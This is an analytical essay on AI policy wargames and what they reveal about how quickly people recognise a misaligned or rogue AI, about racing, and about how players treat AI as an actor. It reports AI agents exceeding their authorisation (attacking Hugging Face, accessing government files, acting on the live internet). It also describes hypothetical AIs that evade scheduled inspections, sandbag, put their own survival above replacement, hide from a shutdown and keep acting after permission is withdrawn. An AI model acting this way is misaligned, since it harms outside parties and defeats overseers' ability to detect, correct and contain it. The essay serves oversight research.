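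How players used ambiguous evidence is more informative, because RAND did not script it. In Robot Insurgency, people with very different backgrounds based their main response on a suspect they could not confirm, tended to favour aggressive action when they feared more attacks, and fell back on defensive measures that made sense whichever suspect was responsible. The observation that players were slow to recognise the AI has much weaker support.

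### Slow attribution when people are to blame

Attribution was also slow in a RAND game with a human attacker. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and fears about its safety, and that then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, law students and academics, again acted as the committee that advises the President.

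Players found it hard to tell protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack apart, and struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. For example, if a crowd blocks the gates of a data centre on the same night that somebody cuts its power, officials may not know whether they are dealing with a demonstration, a crime or an act of war. The crowd may be sincere even if a foreign government encouraged it. Players thought foreign influence campaigns succeed mainly because the people they target already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing.

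City or state officials may be the first to face such an attack. RAND found that they might have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. It recommends that agencies share information faster, that the government decide in advance who leads when a campaign crosses state borders, and that allies attribute attacks jointly.

Players in Societal Warfare struggled in much the same way when the culprit was China, a familiar rival, which makes it less likely that players in Robot Insurgency struggled because they couldn't imagine a rogue AI. If officials learned from Robot Insurgency to suspect an AI sooner, they might take longer to recognise a Chinese campaign like the one in Societal Warfare. Analysing evidence faster would help in both cases, unlike a stronger suspicion of any one culprit. However, RAND wrote both scenarios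 and deliberately mixed several kinds of attack in Societal Warfare, so some confusion was inevitable.

RAND has also drawn together 26 games, held up to February 2026, about a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. Two of the five scenarios concern energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The others are Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. The synthesis describes what players thought a country should prepare, which decisions would matter most once the collapse began, and which playbooks people would need to get through it.

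The synthesis supports the general conclusion that people facing quite different crises want to have plans and technical expertise ready before the crisis starts, though RAND's notetakers look for such wishes in every game. It does not show that 26 groups faced a rogue AI and recognised it late, because Robot Insurgency is not one of the five scenarios, and in Cyber Surprise the evidence points to China.

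### Recognising misalignment before deployment

None of these games tests whether people can recognise a misaligned system before they release it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report that is not based on a game, explains why this may be difficult. Experts have not agreed on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, but independent evaluators check only a limited part of this work. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

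Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new system is misaligned (the numbers here are invented). It has a test that catches 80% of misaligned systems and never raises a false alarm. If the system passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2%. But suppose most misaligned systems behave well during testing, so the test catches only 20% of them. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 8%. The developer sees the same clean result in both cases and may not know which kind of test it has.

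Even a developer who sees a warning sign may not know how to respond. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate risks. One company might call the government over behaviour that another records as a software fault. With open-source models, there may be no developer watching, because anyone can modify a copy and run it without oversight.

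Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Their warning agrees with what players said after the second briefing in Robot Insurgency and doesn't depend on how that briefing described the crisis. It is still hypothetical, since nobody has had to contain such a system.

An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, comes closer to testing early recognition. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how players at a symposium in Washington received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, along with indications that China might have achieved AGI. Some players represented American agencies such as the CIA, and others represented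 foreign governments, including China's.

These players had to decide whether to believe unconfirmed intelligence that an AI was out of control. They debated how to verify it, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the system. The institute gives no results by team, so it is unclear how many players took the warning seriously or how long they needed. One participant, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for any of these events, and he doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all.

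Organisers could use this kind of scenario to test how well players recognise an AI that is out of control. They might give ten groups reports from a laboratory whose AI is out of control, and ten other groups similar reports from a laboratory with an ordinary software fault. If nine of the first ten groups raised the alarm, that would be impressive only if far fewer of the other ten did. Without the second set of groups, organisers can't distinguish players who read the evidence well from players who would suspect a rogue AI whatever the evidence.

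In a later discussion of "warning shots", the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies called indications and warning, in which analysts agree beforehand which signs to watch for and what each would mean. The institute's version has five levels of severity and is meant to help policymakers decide when to pause, reassess and intervene before the danger grows. The institute says policymakers need to ask for the right information but don't need to understand the technical details. In Robot Insurgency, a system like this might have given players an agreed response when they thought there was a 40% chance that an AI had gone rogue. Without one, they had to wait for certainty or act on a guess.

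### How long recognition took in 2026

Real incidents can show how long these delays last outside a scripted game. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a little over a week after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

That is close to the week in Robot Insurgency, but mostly by luck. OpenAI was investigating its own agents and could examine records of what they did. In RAND's scenario, the government has to trace agents that have already spread around the world, perhaps with no owner willing to come forward, which could easily take longer. Even so, OpenAI's monitoring was not enough to identify the source before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

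The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reacted much faster that month. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. When the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, it stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

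The hour began when the institute noticed the transfers, so it measures how long the response took, not how long the agents had been misbehaving. The institute was also well placed to notice, because it had deliberately allowed internet access, the agents were running without the developers' usual cyber safeguards, and the purpose of the exercise was to see what they would do. AI systems in ordinary use are watched less closely. On 9 October, Anthropic reported unintended actions by its Claude models, several of which occurred during regular work rather than tests, though it said the effects were minimal.

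The article argues that people can respond to such incidents without first establishing what the AI intended. By its standard, control has failed when the people responsible can't, in the time available, prevent, interrupt or contain an AI's consequential actions outside its authorised scope. In one example, an operator withdraws a military supply system's permission to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another agent, to which the system had delegated some of the work, keeps redirecting shipments. The confirmation leads the operator to think the problem is over, which delays recognition of the failure. Checking the shipments independently would reveal it even if nobody could explain it.

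Both OpenAI's and the British institute's agents did things nobody had authorised while they were being tested. Intelligence Rising assumes that an unsafe system becomes dangerous to the world when it is deployed, but an agent with internet access can affect outsiders before its developer releases anything. Tests can still reveal at least some unwanted behaviour before deployment, as OpenAI's internal tests did when they led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

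The longest delay involved the Australian government. An OpenAI agent gained access to the government's files in June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August and did not tell the government until September.

Unauthorised access to files may cause no visible damage, which could explain why this incident took longer to discover than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI knew about the incident by August, but needed until September to investigate it, decide what to say, or both. Robot Insurgency has no such delay, because an expert tells the committee everything the scenario allows at the start of each turn. A version with a company team could show how long players hold back information that might embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits.

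RAND's players foresaw that a government would have limited ability to monitor an AI's behaviour and would need the owners or operators of affected networks to report what they saw. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and that they protect employees who come forward. A 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, would have moved the Australian notification up to August, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew. The usual delay in noticing could also be longer than these cases suggest, because a comparison of known incidents leaves out any that nobody has yet discovered.

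## Whether players treat the AI as an actor with goals

Some organisers and players of AI wargames report that players plan around rival states and companies but give little thought to what the AI itself may want or do. A misaligned AI can do damage if nobody asks what it is trying to achieve, even when everyone knows where it is and who owns it.

Treating an AI as an actor means expecting it to pursue goals and to respond to what people do. Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to let an AI system train its successor. If she sees the system as a tool, she will ask how many months this would save. If she sees it as an actor, she will also ask what kind of successor it would prefer to build and whether the system would report the results honestly.

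The evidence that players neglect the AI's goals is limited. It comes mainly from a few accounts of the AI Futures Project's exercise, and nobody appears to have counted how often players do this. Some of those accounts instead describe players who knew the AI might have dangerous goals and gave it power anyway.

### How each game represents the AI

No one plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues run. AI appears only as technologies to research and a safety roll, so teams have no reason to wonder what their system is planning.

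A dice roll can't represent an opponent who adapts. Suppose a company inspects its AI's work on four days out of five. A random fault has a 20% chance of falling on an uninspected day. An AI that knows the schedule and wants to avoid the inspectors will choose an uninspected day every time. A player who has only seen random faults will think the inspections work fairly well.

The scripted agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency game can't adapt to what players do, such as isolating a data centre. The AI player in the AI Futures exercise can respond to everything the other players do, and its goals may be aligned with humanity's, misaligned or a mixture.

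*The Treacherous Turn is finished!* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced a role-playing game in which the players together act as a misaligned AI in the modern world, while the game master controls the humans who try to stop it. A session is therefore better evidence of how people imagine an AI would scheme than of how governments would treat one.

| Game | Who decides what the AI does | What players can misjudge about the AI |
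|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Dice, when a team deploys a system | How likely the system is to be unsafe |
| Robot Insurgency | RAND's researchers, before the game | Whether an AI is behind the attack, and how far it has spread |
| AI Futures exercise | One player, with goals set by dice | What it wants, and how it will respond to them |
| The Treacherous Turn | All the players together | Very little, since they choose its actions |

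Of these four games, only the AI Futures exercise can show whether players misjudge an AI that responds to them. If a team in Intelligence Rising never discusses its AI's goals, that may be because the players understand that, under the rules, the AI doesn't respond to them.

### Accounts from the AI Futures exercise

Adler, writing in June 2025, describes playing an AI that meant no harm but put its own survival first. The other players therefore faced an AI that could sincerely help them for several rounds and then turn against them when someone proposed replacing it. Its early behavior would have given them little warning of this.

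Accounts by people who played human roles are more informative about how players respond to the AI. *AI 92 behind the curve*, a 2024 newsletter by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a game set in 2026 that Kokotajlo ran at a conference that November, several months before the publication of AI 2027. Mowshowitz played OpenAI, at first as Sam Altman. After a dice roll decided a power struggle over a combined American AI project, he played Elon Musk.

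Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, played the AIs. Mowshowitz concluded that everyone would delegate to them without being manipulated, as long as the AIs appeared helpful and aligned. Each player could see that refusing to delegate would only let a rival go ahead, unless everyone agreed to refuse. By the end, players had decided to trust the AIs and accept that everyone would face disaster if the AIs were misaligned.

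Mowshowitz attributes the game's good ending to the dice, which had given the AIs values close to "true morality". The players agreed to a pause at the end, but he thinks it was too loose to work and that misaligned AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one.

These players understood that the AIs might have goals of their own. They delegated because they were competing, much as companies in Intelligence Rising deploy AI because a rival is about to, so reminding them about the AIs' goals would probably have changed little.

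Mowshowitz deliberately neglected alignment during the game. He took his alignment team's worries seriously and gave it what it insisted on, but he paid the subject no more attention than that because he didn't think Altman would have. A player with a higher opinion of Altman might have played the same role quite differently.

Mowshowitz's team took its concerns about alignment to the President, but the woman playing Trump was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. This is the clearest case in these accounts of a player ignoring what an AI might do, though it involves only one message to one player.

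*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post by a participant, describes another game, in which nobody ignored the AI. The game was held in Washington and based on AI 2027, and its players included well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials. The AI went rogue so openly that the participant calls it the biggest warning they could have hoped for. The players organised an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers.

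The players still lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. They had recognised an enemy but gave it months to react, which suggests they underestimated how it would respond. They had also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with it.

The players lost partly because of what they believed about AI. At the end, most agreed that a rogue superintelligence would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else by hacking, manipulating people or using some method they would never think of. Nobody had to play out those moves. A group more sceptical about superintelligence might have decided that it had won, even with the same few computers still infected.

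Players have told other stories in online discussions, some of them second-hand. In one, the American AI was aligned, but it kept announcing that it was deliberately performing below its ability, and its horrified allies assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the AI's player explained that they had done this to ensure a smooth transition. In another game, the AI refused to do more research on making AI more capable until the AI companies put people it trusted in charge.

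In both stories, the AI got everyone's attention by refusing to do what people wanted. Kulveit's AIs appeared helpful, and the other players let them take on more and more work. In a variant called Optimal China, companies' safety tests missed an AI's desire for power because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it avoided. Players may underrate an AI's goals mostly when it cooperates, but a handful of stories can't establish this. People are also more likely to repeat stories in which the AI does something surprising.

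The organisers' statements about many runs don't establish whether players treat the AI as an actor with goals. The AI Futures Project's summary of more than 30 games mentions superintelligence, cyberattacks and wars, but not whether players consulted the AI or considered its goals. According to its description, the podcast interview *Daniel Kokotajlo – Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* explains why so many games end with one person taking over the world. In such an ending, the AI might have obeyed that person or used them, and judging whether players underrated the AI requires knowing which happened.

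### Habit, or too much else to do

If players do neglect the AI's goals, one possible reason is habit. They have spent years using software that either follows instructions or breaks down, so they are not used to considering a program's goals.

A game about animal welfare seems at first to support this. In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, gathered 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw to play an adapted version of the AI 2027 exercise. The scenario began in January 2029, and the group played four rounds in three hours. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

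Players continued to treat AI mainly as equipment. Several teams tried to share AI tools or repurpose them, for example by using a model built to develop meat substitutes to choose campaign targets. The organisers also noted some confusion between narrow AI and AGI. Animal rights advocates had organised a strike by vegan employees at an AI company, which worked until AGI made the strikers replaceable and the US government ordered the company to fire them. In the organisers' account, none of the major events involved an AI acting on goals of its own.

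But Sentient Futures lists no AI among the roles, which include governments, AI companies, farming businesses, advocates, funders and the media. With nobody choosing an AI's actions, AGI could hardly have been anything except a tool. The game therefore can't show what the same 19 people would have done if someone had played the AI.

The animal version better supports another explanation, that human rivals take up all the players' time. Its players had come to discuss animals, but conflict between the United States and China kept pushing that subject aside, and both runs ended with the two countries close to war. The organisers said that next time they might force players to spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. Geopolitics can crowd out an AI's goals in the same way, whether or not players believe that software can have goals.

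The timetable of the AI Futures exercise adds to the problem. In a 12-player game, if a player divided a 30-minute round equally among the 11 others, the AI would get less than three minutes. The version run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance also has only one role for all the AIs.

Real AI systems can talk to millions of people at once. A president who relied on one would probably consult it many times a day, and so would her staff, her generals and her opponents. The game may therefore make the AI easier to overlook than it would be in reality. But more contact would not necessarily make people more careful, because someone who gets good advice from an AI every morning may stop wondering about its motives.

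On this evidence, lack of time explains the neglect better than habit. The President who ignored the alignment concerns was busy with geopolitics, and nothing suggests she considered the AI harmless. Neither explanation shows why players in Mowshowitz's game decided to trust the AIs, which they did knowingly and under competitive pressure.

Facilitators could separate these causes by asking every player, at the start of each round, to write down what they think the AI wants and will do next. If players then became more cautious, they had previously lacked the time or the habit of thinking about the AI's goals. If they wrote "it may be planning to replace us" and delegated to it anyway, competition would be the better explanation. The written guesses would also show when anyone first suspected the AI, which players now have to reconstruct from memory.

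### When a person plays the AI

When a human plays the AI, there is the opposite risk, that it will scheme more than a real system would. The player has a secret and a set of goals, and an AI that quietly did its work for four hours would be dull to play and might make the game disappointing.

People who play the AI may also bring their own theories to the role. According to his newsletter's archive, Adler published an article on the danger of AI systems with a survival instinct 13 days before his account of playing such a system. His knowledge probably made the character more convincing. But the character's behaviour reflects what an AI safety researcher expects from a misaligned AI, so it can't be independent evidence that a misaligned AI would behave that way.

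Instructions also matter. When League and Dawson gave one side in their simulated crisis new tactical nuclear weapons, the AI models still avoided nuclear war. Nuclear war began only once that side had an explicit goal. Human players might respond to their instructions similarly. A player whose instructions put self-preservation first will look for threats to the character's survival, and may find them in proposals nobody meant as a threat.

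A human player can also make the AI too much like a person. One player naturally gives it one personality and one plan, whereas hundreds of separate agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Copies of a real system might cooperate, work against each other or follow different instructions from different users. As Adler acknowledges, a person's plans are also probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. The exercise may therefore exaggerate how determined an AI is to gain power and understate its ability to do so.

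The other players can also see somebody playing the AI and may know that dice could have made it misaligned, a hint that an executive using an ordinary AI product does not get. When players delegate to the AI despite this hint, as in Mowshowitz's game, their choice is therefore better evidence of what real leaders might do than when they become suspicious and shut it down, as in Washington.

Some designers want AI models to play roles in these games. The AI Futures Project's *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes a plan for an online version that millions of people might eventually play, in which language models might control the other characters. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* lists a game in which an AI plays an AGI.

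A language model could hold separate conversations with every player at once, which a person playing the AI can't. Its portrayal of a more advanced system would still be speculative, and might draw on stories about rogue AI in its training texts. But an online game could save every conversation, so organisers could finally count how many players asked the AI what it wanted before giving it more power.

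## What changes when the rules, roles or players change

A pattern that comes from real incentives should appear in games with different rules, roles and players. The three series allow only a partial check of this. In the table below, "scripted" means the organisers wrote the event into the scenario. "Not testable" means the game has no role or rule through which the pattern could appear. "Not reported" means the pattern could have appeared, but nobody has published whether it did.

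| Pattern | Intelligence Rising | RAND's "Day After" games | AI Futures exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players race before safety is settled | Observed | Not testable | Observed |
| Agreements come late and break | Observed | Not testable | Late: observed; broken: not reported |
| Governments take over companies, partner with them or defer | Observed | Partly scripted | Not reported |
| Players learn late that an AI is out of control | Not testable | Scripted | Observed once |
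| Players treat the AI as a tool | Not testable | Not testable | Observed once |

The entries for the AI Futures exercise are based on a few players' accounts, so they show that something happened but not how often. RAND's entry on companies refers to Two Moonshots, in which the script had a company ask for help but the players chose what to offer.

No pattern is marked "observed" in all three columns. Racing comes closest, because some of RAND's players wanted to speed up American AI development even though they had no rival team to race. But the series differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. Cases where somebody changed one feature of a game and kept most of the rest are more useful.

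### Changing which government is cautious

One player has described two runs of the AI Futures exercise in which different governments were cautious. In one, which was similar to a scenario called Plan A, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

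In the Optimal China run, the Chinese government had those qualities instead, and considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected real companies, governments and safety groups to act, and this time the AIs won easily.

The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and influence abroad. If talks fail, it can keep racing and will probably win, at some risk that AI takes over. China therefore has good reason to accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the benefits. A cautious China has little to offer an American government that is ahead and unworried. In the game, China couldn't even win support for its proposal from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

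An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which side is worried about an AI takeover. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 points to the United States, sharing the benefits with China is worth 50, and racing carries a 20% chance of a takeover, which would mean a loss of 300 points. A US government that ignores the risk expects 100 points from racing and refuses to share. One that takes the risk seriously expects 20 points from racing (80% of 100, minus 20% of 300), so it prefers to share. China gains nothing if the United States wins alone, so it accepts sharing in either case.

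This fits the view that incentives matter more than awareness of the danger. The Chinese government in Optimal China understood the danger but could not change what the United States stood to gain. The run similar to Plan A is weaker evidence because the US government's wish to pause was written into the scenario. The run shows that other players went along with a pause, but not that a real government would want one.

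The two runs also differed in ways unrelated to governments. A random draw decides the AI's goals, and in Optimal China it gave the AI the goal of gaining power, within some ethical limits. A friendlier AI might have led to a good ending whatever China did. The scenario also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. An organiser thought China could have bargained more aggressively from the start and wanted to try again.

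The AIs' victory also depended on how persuasive they were. Everyone important had AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between humans. People influenced by the AIs then rewrote the document that defined the AIs' values. The player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. If the facilitator had ruled that most officials ignored their AI advisers, the same Chinese strategy might have worked better.

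A fairer test would keep the AI's goals, its persuasive ability and the starting date the same in every version, and run each version with several groups. Because each version was run only once, the result shows that the choice of cautious government might matter a great deal, but not that it usually does.

### Changing the goal in games between AI models

Researchers can more easily rerun a crisis with one rule changed when the players are AI models. Such games are useful here only as evidence of how a game's design affects play, since models may not respond to a rule as people would.

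League and Dawson's article in the online defence and security publication War on the Rocks covers three versions of their border crisis. The models avoided war in the first two, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations in the version where neither side had new weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in the third, which told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found much more escalation. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 crisis games against each other or themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself.

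Payne's rules reward escalation directly. Each turn, both sides choose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action has a numerical value that the models can't see. Territory then shifts towards the side whose action has the higher value, in proportion to the difference, and a side that gains enough territory wins.

For example, a limited military probe has a value of 50 and a major conventional assault 80. If one side probes while the other assaults, the gap is 30. If the first side makes a minor pullback (-25) instead, the gap grows to 105, and that side loses three and a half times as much territory, all else being equal.

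The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they expect any concession to ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that concessions lose territory under the game's rules.

The briefings also discourage concessions. One warns that allies will defect if the leader backs down, and another says that failing to strike first means certain destruction.

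Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of its eight games against other models. But the games with deadlines also used different crises, including the one in which players were urged to strike first, so Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from that of the story.

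Chance also contributed to the worst outcomes. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

How far a crisis escalated also depended on which models played, so the rules can't fully explain escalation, even in a game that rewards it. In a crisis about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities within 16 turns. In the same crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

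The two studies can be set side by side according to whether the game assigned a goal and whether it offered a menu:

| | No assigned goal | Assigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Players invent their moves** | No war in two versions (League and Dawson) | Nuclear use (League and Dawson) |
| **Players choose from a menu** | Neither study tried this | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games (Payne) |

The top row suggests that a goal can lead to nuclear use without a menu, but these studies don't show whether a menu alone could. Comparing the two rows doesn't help much, because Payne's game also had its own scoring, deadlines and accidents. The evidence in the top row is also limited, since League and Dawson ran each version only a few times.

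Even clear results from AI models might not apply to people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to 48 teams of human experts and to three OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models matched the human teams on roughly half of the possible actions but differed on the rest.

The models also responded oddly to instructions. When the briefing listed the President's priorities, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. GPT-4 did not, though it became less likely to order crews to hold their fire. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Newer models may behave differently, but these results are a good reason not to use AI players to study how the choice of human players affects a game.

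### Changing the players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort the 43 games of Intelligence Rising by who played them. Twenty-two were for university courses, other training courses, academics or student groups. Seven were for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five took place at effective altruism conferences, four were for AI companies, two were for insurers and three are listed as "other". There is no category for governments, so probably few of the people who played presidents and ministers had worked for a government.

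The games were also held in a narrow range of places. Twenty-one took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in Belgium, Sweden or France, and one in Singapore. The other eight were entirely remote.

A player's profession affected how they played. People with technical backgrounds concentrated on AI capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation, institutions and markets. A group of engineers might therefore produce a faster race than a group of regulators under the same rules. The study doesn't report results separately by type of group, so readers can't check this from the published record.

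The dates of the games allow a rough comparison between less and more informed players, because players knew more about AI risk as time went on. The study lists 27 games before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16 after. In the early turns of a game, especially before ChatGPT, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms.

No team in either period waited before deploying, but the facilitators found that better-informed players steered the game towards the hardest problems of races and coordination.

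This counts against ignorance as an explanation, but it does little to distinguish the effect of incentives from that of game design, because the incentives and the main rules stayed the same throughout. Better-informed players had also had more chance to learn how an AI race is supposed to go.

Players in the same room were more engaged than those online, and they invented more creative actions because teammates could argue face to face. But the facilitators say the stories of the games did not change, so racing probably isn't caused by online players being distracted.

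The designers also tried extra teams in early, unstructured versions of the game. Actors that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly regulate it had few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome, which was one reason to limit the game to a few powerful states and companies. Their lack of influence may also have resulted from how the early facilitators judged their moves. For example, a small country that makes an essential part for chip factories would matter a great deal if the facilitator let it stop exports.

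Despite their different backgrounds, RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups agreed that they needed faster ways to trace an attack, but they did not agree on how to fight the AI. The third explanation predicts this, though the groups had all received the same briefing, which made their agreement on tracing likely.

### How players portray China

Players in Intelligence Rising portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Teams playing the Chinese government tended to put research effort into safety, either directly or through the Chinese company, and to raise the subject with American companies. This would be an important finding if it reflected real Chinese policy.

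The players are a more likely source. Many felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, and people who know little about how Chinese officials think may fall back on what they themselves would do. For players already concerned about AI risk, that would often mean taking safety seriously. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that a player's confidence in a role may not make the portrayal accurate, so someone who finds it easy to play a Western leader could be just as wrong.

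The rules probably contributed too. China has no elections to interrupt its plans, and its government can nationalise a company without the extra checks a US team may face. This makes it easier for a China team to invest in safety than for a US team, which has to bargain with companies and win votes.

Players bring their own knowledge to a map even when the names of countries are removed. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a game about nuclear escalation in which players treated a large country at the top of the board as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the board had no such labels.

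Organisers could test whether players' beliefs about China affect the results by running Intelligence Rising with the Chinese team's exact scores and rules, but calling the country Green and telling players it is a democracy. If players became less careful about safety, their beliefs about China would explain part of the pattern. If they stayed just as careful, the rules would be a better explanation. Running the original game with Chinese officials and researchers would be a more direct check on how it portrays China.

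The organisers of Optimal China, the AI Futures exercise, told the China player to be cautious, so that result can't be used to confirm the careful China seen in Intelligence Rising.

### The facilitators' influence

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising acknowledge that designing and running the game meant "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and recruit new facilitators through their professional networks.

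Facilitators can contribute to one of the study's recurring patterns, in which a public breakthrough lets several teams reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. The breakthrough can come from a team, but a facilitator can also introduce it as an independent discovery, perhaps to give every team something to do late in the game. The study doesn't say how often facilitators did this.

Players can also influence the rules. Computing power caused so many disputes that, at a participant's request, the designers added a mechanism to represent it. This may have made the game more realistic, but it also encourages later players to fight over computing power.

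The study's list of games offers a way to measure the facilitators' influence. Of the 43 games, 33 had a single facilitator. Shahar Avin ran 12 of these, Ross Gruetzemacher 11 and James Fox 10. If players raced and broke treaties equally often under all three, differences in the facilitators' rulings probably did not cause the patterns. If treaties nearly always failed under one facilitator and often held under another, the study's general statements about treaties would be misleading.

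The published findings combine all three facilitators' games, so nobody outside the team can yet compare one facilitator's games with another's. Even with full records, the comparison would be limited because the facilitators ran games for different kinds of groups, shared lessons as they went and began with similar ideas about AI. The influence of a belief that all three hold, such as that races are dangerous, would not show up as a difference between their games.

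The facilitators' purpose also matters, because they created the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A charity with the same aim now owns it. A session in which everyone cooperates and nothing goes wrong would serve that aim less well, so the facilitators had a reason to find disasters instructive, and only people with that reason judged the players' actions. This doesn't mean that the facilitators steered games towards disaster, and they report successful games as well as failures.

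Facilitators had little financial motive to exaggerate. About half of the games were unpaid, and when a client did pay, facilitators received a fixed rate or, often, nothing.

### How independent the series are

Agreement between wargame series is more convincing when they are unlikely to share the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a series' design would make players race even though real companies would not. Three series designed independently would all mislead in this way only 12.5% of the time, but three that copied one set of assumptions would do so 50% of the time, so the second and third would add almost no evidence to the first.

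The real series lie between those extremes. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise both attract people who already worry about AI risk, and both assume that AI will progress quickly and that the leading developer could gain enormous power. When players race in both exercises, they may be responding to real incentives or to beliefs that the two groups share.

Taiwan, for example, becomes a target in some games of both series, although their rules are quite different. But the designers and players all know that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the agreement between the series mostly reflects what everyone knew before the games began.

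An incident in Optimal China is more informative, because it came from a chain of events in the game. Missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because each month's new chips were now a larger share of what was left. For example, if one month's production had equalled 2% of existing AI chips, destroying three-quarters of those chips would have raised that share to 8%. Organisers who thought of Taiwan only as a place to invade might not have expected this.

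RAND's games are the most independent of the three. Their players include many former officials, they have no technology tree or described win condition, and their analysts take notes during play. Their results partly disagree with those of Intelligence Rising, since some players in Two Moonshots would have given up part of the American lead for safety. This suggests that RAND's players were not just repeating the same story, though they also had less to lose by recommending restraint.

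Funding could also link different series of games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the Long Term Future Fund, which has ties to effective altruism, as the first funder of their research, followed by a private donor. If two series shared a funder, the same people may have chosen which games to support, though that would not make the results wrong. Organisers could help by stating who paid for each game, who wrote its scenario and how the players heard about it.

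### A controlled comparison

A 2023 experiment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, could serve as a model for a better test. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, were randomly divided into two groups. Both groups faced the same crisis between fictional states and an opponent whose moves followed a script, but only one group knew how advanced the opponent's AI was. The two groups still chose similar mixtures of diplomatic, economic and military responses.

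The random division makes it unlikely that one group contained more aggressive people. But with about 15 players in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, such as a rise from 25% to 75% in the share who chose a given response. It would usually miss a rise from 25% to 45%. Players in the same room also discussed the crisis, so their choices were not fully independent.

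In Lamparth's larger experiment, human teams responded differently when China tried to escalate than when it wanted to keep things as they were. The accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew had no significant effect. An opponent's scripted behaviour can therefore change what players do, which is a reason to use live rivals when studying races.

An experiment on racing could vary both what the first company to deploy would gain, which represents the real incentive, and the scoring, which is part of the game's design. In half of the games, the briefing would say that the first company to deploy gets a permanent lead, and in the other half that rivals will catch up within a year. Half of the teams would have a formal win condition that rewards deploying first, while the others would have no score and would act as their organisation would.

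This gives four versions. Organisers would randomly assign ten groups to each and record whether the first team able to deploy decided to wait for more safety tests. The table shows invented results for two simple cases, counting how many of the ten groups had that team wait.

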